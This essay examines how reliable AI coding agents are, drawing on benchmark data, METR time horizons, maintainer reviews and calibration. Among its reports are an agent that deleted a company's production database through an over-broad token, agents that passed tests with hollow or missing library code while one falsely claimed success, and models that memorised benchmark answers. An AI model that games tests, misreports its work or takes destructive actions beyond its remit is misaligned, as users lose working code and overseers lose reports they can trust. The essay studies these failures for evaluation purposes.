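Still, the distinction fits what programmers reported. Willison's port had a working original and a thorough set of tests, and Karpathy trusted models with his tokenizer in October 2025 because he could compare the result with a version he understood. In January he complained that models made wrong assumptions and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, faults that tests can miss.

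The time it takes to check an agent's work can matter more than how often the agent fails. Suppose an agent fails at 20% of jobs that would each take a programmer two hours by hand. If a five-minute check reveals every failure, and the programmer redoes the failed jobs, each job takes an average of 29 minutes of the programmer's time (5 + 0.2 × 120). If the check takes 90 minutes of careful reading, the average is 114 minutes, only six minutes less than doing the job by hand. A quick check that misses half the failures would leave one job in ten broken without anyone knowing.

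Gorman's formula can express the same idea. If a model gets 90% of steps right and checks catch 99% of its errors, it can take 105 steps before its chance of finishing without an uncaught error falls below 90%. If the checks catch only 10% of its errors, it can take one step. Gorman and the second camp therefore agree that checks matter, but they disagree about how much programming work can be checked well. Gorman stresses the errors that no automated check is designed to catch. The second camp thinks that some jobs produce few such errors, and that an agent can safely do those jobs alone.

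Spotting an error quickly isn't always enough, however. The loss at PocketOS was obvious almost at once, and Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. By then the volume was gone. A team also needs to know whether it can reverse an agent's actions before it lets the agent act on a live system.

### The reply that people make mistakes too

Those who think agents have crossed a threshold can reply that people also write bugs and delete things, so it is unfair to demand perfection from agents. Gorman gives this reply some support when he describes 99.9% reliability per step as far better than the vast majority of development teams have ever achieved. Companies already use tests, backups and limited permissions to guard against programmers' mistakes, and they can do the same for agents.

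The aftermath of the PocketOS deletion supports this. Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used a route that bypassed that protection. Railway has since extended the delay to that route, so the same mistake would now do far less damage. Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. The token he had made for managing web addresses could also delete live data, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, similarly calls such disasters "tool failures", though his company sells database tools.

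An undo button only helps if someone notices the error in time, and 48 hours may not be enough to notice that an agent has rounded some invoices wrongly. Abdelwahab also writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. None of these writers compares how often people and agents fail at the same work, so the reply is fair only as an objection to demanding perfection.

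The programmer Steve Yegge goes much further in *The Shape of Things to Come* (2026), which offers to show readers how to get agents to work all night on massive problems and announces "the end of human code review". It is written as a report from 12 months in the future, so it is partly a forecast. Yegge's own experience also shows why someone needs to keep watching the agents. Gas Town, his earlier system for running them, worked "brilliantly" up to Claude Opus 4.6. It broke down with the newer Opus 4.7, which kept tinkering with Gas Town itself instead of doing the real work. Yegge charges companies six-figure fees to teach his methods, and Gorman sells training too, so both have a financial interest in the argument.

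### Where the three views part

Several questions of fact divide the three views. The first is how often agents finish long tasks, and whether the improvement extends to the 90% and 99% levels as well as 50%. Gorman expects success to collapse as tasks get longer, while those who see a threshold crossed expect agents to finish most long tasks. The view that reliability follows checkability depends on how often work that passes its tests is actually complete, because a quick check is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. People have to check everything unless agents can recognize and admit their failures, which would let people concentrate on the doubtful results. The views also differ on how far clearer instructions, better tools and more computing effort can reduce failures, which would show whether the problem lies in the models or in how people use them. The last disagreement is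 about how much time human review takes and how many of the remaining faults it catches. Gorman relies on reviewers to find what the automated checks miss, while Yegge expects to do without reviewers.

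## How long a task agents can finish, and how often

Gorman expects agents' success to collapse as tasks get longer. METR has measured how quickly it falls, rating each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The task length at which the best public models still succeed half the time, called the time horizon, rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, or more than three working days, in November 2026. Agents usually need much less time than that, because they tend to work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

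### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.

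METR then runs the agent six times on every task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. An automatic check scores each run, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

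METR times people who are new to each task, so someone who already knows the code would often be faster. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success.

### From one hour to 27

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a Planned Obsolescence post by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

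| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
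| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

METR gets these ranges by redrawing tasks and runs at random from its own results and recalculating the horizon each time. They show how far the estimate might move with a different selection of tasks. Models that attempt the same tasks share much of this uncertainty, so METR may be able to tell which of two models is better even when their ranges overlap. The ranges widen towards the bottom of the table because strong models fail few of the tasks, which leaves little data on where the curve should fall. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the others.

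The table gives mixed support to the idea of a sudden change in November 2025. The horizon grew by a factor of 1.5 in the three and a half months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. At METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, it would have grown by a factor of nearly 1.8. On the older task set, it grew by a factor of 2.1 over the same period, a little faster than the trend.

People who used Anthropic's models saw a bigger change. On the older set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released eight weeks later, had a horizon of 289 minutes. When METR reran those tasks on new testing software, the gap was smaller, with horizons of 164 and 270 minutes. This fits Willison's account of Claude Code becoming useful to him with Opus 4.5, even if the best available models were improving at roughly their usual pace. The biggest measured jump in the table came with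 Opus 4.6 in February, after Karpathy had handed most of his coding to agents.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore added harder tasks with checkable answers. On these, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every four months and a little more over those 20 months or so. The two rates needn't match, because the tasks changed in between and such changes can greatly affect a horizon. The January revision alone raised GPT-5's by 55%.

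In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that agents would be able to finish 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that guess much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's. The November figure is far closer to the first guess, though again the tasks differ.

### How firm the numbers are

The analysis adds uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6's falling from about 14.5 hours to 12.

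In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than usual by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

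The pace of improvement is therefore better established than the horizon of any one model, as long as each doubling of task length is about equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found an exception. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This weakens the case for steady progress before 2025 more than the case for progress since then, because every horizon in the table is longer than 30 minutes.

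### From 50% success to 99%

Few people would give an agent a three-day job that it has a 50% chance of failing. Agents are dependable only on shorter tasks, and how much shorter depends on how failures build up.

Gorman's formula treats a task as a chain of steps that a single uncaught error ruins, and the same idea works with hours in place of steps. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour's worth of work, an agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the task length it completes half the time. If *h* is 27 hours, the agent would complete a 54-hour task a quarter of the time. It would complete a task 80% of the time when 2^(−*t*/27) equals 0.8, which gives *t* = 27 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 8.7 hours.

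This constant-risk model is simpler than METR's curve, and the choice of curve matters a lot at high success rates. The table compares this model with three curves of METR's type that differ in steepness. The values of *k* are illustrative, not METR's fitted values. All four curves have a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Model of failure | 80% success at | 99% success at |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 8.7 h | 23 min |
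| Logistic, *k* = 2 | 13.5 h | 2 h 43 min |
| Logistic, *k* = 1 | 6 h 45 min | 16 min |
| Logistic, *k* = 0.5 | 1 h 41 min | 10 seconds |

So two agents with the same 50% horizon could differ widely, with one 99% reliable on jobs of almost three hours and the other only on jobs of ten seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because the result would depend heavily on choices like these. Measuring one would also require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A broken task would also distort the result more.

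METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon reliably. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester would need to see it complete about 300 separate tasks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). METR's revised set has 228 tasks of all lengths, and most are far too long to use for this. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends. That is a reasonable guess about the growth rate, but it can't be used to work out how long the 99% horizon is today.

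Like Gorman's formula, the constant-risk model does not account for an agent's ability to repair its own mistakes. A better agent might succeed more often mainly because it repairs more of its mistakes. Its success rate would then fall more slowly as tasks get longer than its mistake rate would suggest.

### The same task several times

METR ran each task six times, and the results show another problem with the model. GPT-5's horizon on the older task set was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

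Most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks therefore depended on the task, not on bad luck in a single run. This helps explain why programmers can describe the same agent so differently. It will seem dependable to someone whose work is mostly like the first third of the tasks and useless to someone whose work is mostly like the second third, even though it averages about 50% across the two groups combined. Starting again after a failure would help only with the tasks in the mixed group.

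Opus 4.6 was less consistent on longer work. Cotra counted 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least once in six runs, but only four (21%) all six times. Its average success rate on the 19 tasks was therefore between 30% and 65%, depending on how often it solved the ten tasks with mixed results.

Consistency matters most when someone gives an agent the same kind of job repeatedly. If an agent updates a project's external libraries every weekday with an 80% success rate, it will get through only about one week in three without a failure. To do so nine weeks out of ten, it would need a success rate of about 98%.

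If the agent with the 80% success rate can retry whenever a check rejects its work, it will succeed within two attempts 96% of the time and within three attempts 99.2% of the time. This assumes that the check catches every failure and that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. GPT-5's results show that the second assumption is often false.

### Harder tasks on Terminal-Bench

The choice of tasks can change a score more than the choice of model. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks for version 2.1. The instructions for one task had called for PostgreSQL code, but its tests were written for output from a different database system, Spark SQL. After the repairs, each task could be solved by at least one agent. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard for that version, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code both score about 83%, plus or minus about two points,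 so the benchmark no longer shows which is better.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 harder tasks. In the team's accompanying comparison, Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Five other models scored between 74% and 80% on version 2.1 and between 14% and 22% on version 3.0. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the highest score on version 3.0, at 34.4%. Fable 5 was the same model in both tests, so neither score can be its general success rate.

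The lower score also partly reflects skills other than coding, because the new tasks include mathematical proofs, circuit designs, music scores and business decisions. The team set out to find problems at the limit of what agents can do, so a programmer who builds ordinary web pages will probably see results closer to those on the older version. But the harder tasks show differences between models more clearly. Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0.

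Some of the failures came from the test conditions. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team adjusted the time, memory and processing power for each task, and agents ran out of time less often. The team also revised 20 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66, according to Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark. In the newest scores on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, for version 4.1, an agent called Copilot Fusion leads with 71.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both have 65.8%.

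That is about twice the best score on version 3.0, but the test also changed, so the newer models can't be credited with the whole increase. Extra time and better instructions tend to raise scores, while removing tasks that every strong agent can solve lowers them. Fable 5 has not been run on version 4.1, so there is no good way to separate these effects from real progress. The top agent still fails more than a quarter of the tasks.

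### Tasks without clear, fast feedback

All of these benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark. Developers train models in much the same way, by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, which works best when a program can check for success quickly. Agents could therefore do better on benchmarks than on work where success is slow to appear or hard to define.

METR's November update included some work of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on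 coding and optimization tasks.

Neither example is programming, but programmers make similar judgments when they decide what a feature should do or whether a design will still make sense in a year. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, which suggests a lag and shows no sign of a fixed limit. METR had seen a milder version of the problem in software, where agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

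### Half of the jobs at OpenAI

The most direct evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's measurements of its own staff's use of agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI had enough computing power for this work, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of agents a day.

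These results are much lower than METR's would suggest. Under the constant-risk model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a three-hour task about 93% of the time. A 46% success rate on three-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of about 2.7 hours, a tenth as long, and the March figure corresponds to about 1.4 hours. By this rough calculation, the horizon on OpenAI's real work nearly doubled in seven months, growing about half as fast as METR's horizon.

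Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar argument with larger numbers. Using data from OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates that the real research tasks agents complete 80% of the time are only minutes long. Naam's boldest comparison is with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI. But that horizon is extrapolated from models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. METR's November figure was about the same length at 50% success, so its 80% horizon must be well below that. When Naam compares matching models, the ratio for OpenAI is 33 to one, which is smaller but still very large.

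Several differences between the tasks could account for part of it. METR times newcomers, whereas OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows its systems. A job that takes that person three hours might take a newcomer days. Some research tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, while benchmark tasks normally have known solutions. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and if they choose harder ones as the models improve, the completion rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

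METR's figures are therefore better for comparing models over time, and OpenAI's better show what happens when an expert hands over an unfinished piece of a large project. The difference between 79% and 25% probably matters more to someone deciding what to delegate. Serving code may be harder to write. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the difference, because a programmer can run serving code and measure its speed and output.

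Newer models have also fallen short at other workplaces. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

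## Whether passing the tests means the work is done

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench count a task as done when its hidden tests pass. A maintainer, the person who decides what goes into a shared codebase, also wants readable code that fits the rest of the project. In a study published in March 2026, METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the agent-written changes that had passed the tests.

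### What maintainers thought of changes that passed

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation builder Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests, covering 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. It asked them to review as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests.

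Reviewers disagree, and they may be stricter about an old issue than the project was at the time. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent whose changes were accepted as often as the human-written ones would score 100%.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues, and maintainers accept 24 of those changes. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives an adjusted score of about 35%, compared with 60% from the tests. In METR's data, the average gap between the two scores was 24 percentage points, or 35 points without the adjustment.

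The adjustment is based on only 47 reviews, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted score in the example would be 44% at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain, though a gap remains in both cases.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Sonnet 3.7 passed the tests more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing changes that didn't properly fix the issue. More of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models by this standard. A failed fix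 is a bigger problem for users than clumsy code, because they may not notice that the bug is still there.

METR notes that each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. An agent could probably have fixed many of the style problems after a single comment, or avoided them with better instructions. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the study doesn't include the releases soon afterwards that won over Willison and others. Test scores rose about ten points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the difference is smaller and not statistically significant when METR counts only the models that were the best available at release, so it is unclear whether the gap is growing.

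### Newer models and maintainers' standards

METR does not appear to have repeated the study with 2026 models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and listed what they would require before merging a solution (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution that misses any requirement classed as a blocker scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

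One FrontierCode task asked for a single function that would print every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero. The objection is sound, but a reviewer could have had the problem fixed in a minute. A zero can therefore mean that a change was almost ready.

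Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has harder tasks than the previous version, with reference solutions that change 67% more files on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. An agent that corrected Django's ASCII validator but overlooked the Unicode one would fall short on thoroughness.

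These scores can't replace METR's estimate because they are weighted averages of many criteria, some judged by a language model, and because Cognition chose hard tasks. They do show that the strongest models of autumn 2026 still often miss maintainers' requirements on a first attempt at hard tasks.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Some changes that pass the tests are incorrect, regardless of what maintainers think of their style. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for code that SWE-bench Verified's tests never reached, and wrote plausible but incorrect fixes to see whether the tests would catch them. They used the results to strengthen the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. About one in five of the top 30 agents' previously passing changes then failed. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

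Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit in which auditors removed one block of changes from each reference solution and ran the official checks on what was left. In DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 of 66 tasks accepted output that the auditors had deliberately corrupted and confirmed to be defective. Agents could have got undeserved passes on any of these tasks, but they didn't necessarily do so on all of them.

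### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct solutions, which was one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. Of the 138 problems it audited, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, like the pylint one, and 18.8% had tests that were too wide, like the SymPy one.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify, but the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the issue about trailing newlines in usernames, and the code that fixed it, from the task's ID alone. A model that has memorized such details can pass an unfair test that a capable programmer would fail. OpenAI concluded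 that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% faulty tasks, is now labeled "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the 731 public tasks in which an automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Some have overly strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main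 problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best models' pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. It might do this by submitting incomplete fixes that weak tests accept, guessing what an unfair test checks for, or remembering the original solution, and the score doesn't show which.

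Repairing a benchmark takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that automated audits had flagged. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. The best models already solve most of the remaining tasks.

The two kinds of error pull a score in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. If an agent passes a share *P* of its tasks, a fraction *f* of those passes are wrong, and a fraction *r* of its failures were really correct, then the share of tasks it truly completes is

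*P*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *P*)*r*

If *f* is 20%, close to what Yu and colleagues found, and *r* is a generous 50%, an agent with a pass rate of 40% would really complete 62% of its tasks, but one with a pass rate of 80% would complete only 74%. The same faulty tests can therefore understate a weak agent's performance and overstate a strong one's. Real values of *f* and *r* will differ between agents, but as scores rise, wrongly accepted work matters more because there are fewer failed tasks that might actually be correct.

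### A perfect score without the library

The tests in these benchmarks are hidden, but programmers usually give an agent tests to run while it works. *Building to the Test*, by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz of Microsoft (2026), examines what agents do when they have such tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had to take a working data table built with React, a toolkit for web interfaces, and rebuild it in Angular, a rival toolkit. The result had to be a library of reusable parts that other programmers could put into their own applications.

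The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behavior. A library does nothing visible by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. In some runs, the agents could run the tests as often as they liked. They saw each test's name and result, but not its code. In half of those runs, the instructions also warned them to use the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

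After each run, Ma and colleagues checked four parts of the library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a part as dead if the library contained it but the demo used its own copy, and as absent if the library had no working version. Each cell in the table covers three runs.

| Tests available to the agent | Opus 4.7: tests passed | Opus 4.7: runs with dead or absent parts | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: runs with dead or absent parts |
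|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 165, 177, 189 | 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 |
| Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 |

Without the tests, both agents built real but unfinished libraries. With the tests available, all but one run passed 221 or 222 of them, but in seven of the twelve runs at least one part of the library was dead or missing. The lower-scoring run, by GPT-5.5, never ran the tests. It built a real library and passed 161.

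To confirm the result, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. When they disabled column resizing in one of GPT-5.5's libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demo ran its own copy of the resizing code. The same change to one of Opus 4.7's libraries made 12 of the 29 tests fail. In another run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented the table and that 222 tests passed, although it had put everything in one 1,758-line file and built no library.

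A correct library would have passed all the tests, but they only measured how the table behaved in the demo, and the request was for a library. Any of the high-scoring runs would have satisfied someone who only wanted a working table on one page, while a team planning to reuse the library in ten applications could have received nothing it could use.

The experiment covered one task and two models in one harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI, and Ma and colleagues say they don't know how common the problem is. Their results also don't support hiding the tests. The best outcomes came from Opus 4.7's three runs with both the tests and the warning, which all produced a working library and a perfect score. But the agent still skipped work the tests didn't measure. In those runs it wrote no tests of its own and didn't prepare the library for publication, although it had done both in every run without the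 tests.

### Research that ran but failed

Some work has no test suite that could show it is finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, one question to each agent. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

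The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the harness, which the researchers had to patch. Nine of the eleven project members who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

These were the rejections that Kapoor and colleagues cited, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but gave them up after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers they could consult raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

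Unlike GPT-5.5 with its missing library, these agents didn't hide the problem. One submitted its paper with a note that its own review had rated it a "Weak Reject". Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments in the final papers. The work was technically competent, but it didn't answer the question.

The reviewers assessed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had their own favored approach to each question. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't instead report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar problems, so the choice of model or harness is less likely to have caused them. But producing a publishable research paper is much harder than a typical programming job. An earlier agent from the same project, running Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone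 app by itself.

Ordinary office work seems to fall in between. In an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra an average of 65% of the available marks on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. The marks include partial credit, so this score doesn't mean that 65% of the tasks were ready to use.

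### What would settle the question

A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that the work is done either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things slower. Of the merged changes, 28 came with tests, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show an improvement. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed agent-written code in 182 projects after it was merged. When the share of changes a project merged without review was ten percentage points higher, its agent-written code needed about 6% more maintenance. Projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that reviewing would have prevented the extra work.

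A pass rate measures how often an agent's code does what the tests check. It is useful for comparing models on the same tasks if the tests are sound and the difference is large. It doesn't show how many of the changes are ready to merge. Subtracting the 24-point gap in METR's study from a 2026 score wouldn't give a reliable estimate of that either, because the models, tasks and tests have all changed.

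A better study would give current agents and human programmers the same recent issues, too new for any model to have seen the solutions. Maintainers would review the changes without knowing who wrote them, with the project's usual checks running, and the agents and programmers could revise their work after comments. The researchers would record the hidden test results, the maintainers' first and final decisions, and the time each review took, then follow the merged code for at least six months to count bugs and reversals. The study would need about 350 human-written changes, compared with METR's 47, to reduce the uncertainty in the human acceptance rate from roughly 13 percentage points either way to five.

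## Whether agents can predict their own failures

If agents could tell which of their changes were likely to fail, maintainers could concentrate on those. Researchers test this by asking an agent to estimate its chance of success as a percentage, then comparing the estimate with the result. On coding tasks, the estimates have usually been far too high, and not much higher when the agent succeeded than when it failed.

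### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how well stated chances match outcomes. A well-calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance. Discrimination is how well the stated chances separate successes from failures. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks and complete five. The first gives every task a 50% chance, so it is well calibrated, but its estimates don't separate successes from failures. The second gives a 95% chance to the tasks it completes and 90% to those it fails, so it discriminates perfectly but is overconfident. The third gives a 100% chance to the tasks it completes and 0% to those it fails, so both its calibration and discrimination are perfect.

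| Agent | Stated chances | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every task | Perfect | 0.5 |
| B | 95% for the five successes, 90% for the five failures | 42.5 points too high on average | 1 |
| C | 80% for four successes and one failure, 20% for one success and four failures | Perfect | 0.8 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher estimate, with ties counted as half. Agent C has 25 such pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 16 of them, the two tie in eight, and the failure has the higher estimate in one, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

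Agent A shows why good calibration isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that always guessing the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about which answers are right. Agent B's estimates look much worse, but its user could soon learn that a stated 90% means failure. Recalibration does this systematically by using past results to convert stated chances into realistic ones. It can't help Agent A. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) notes that the standard methods keep the estimates in the same order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

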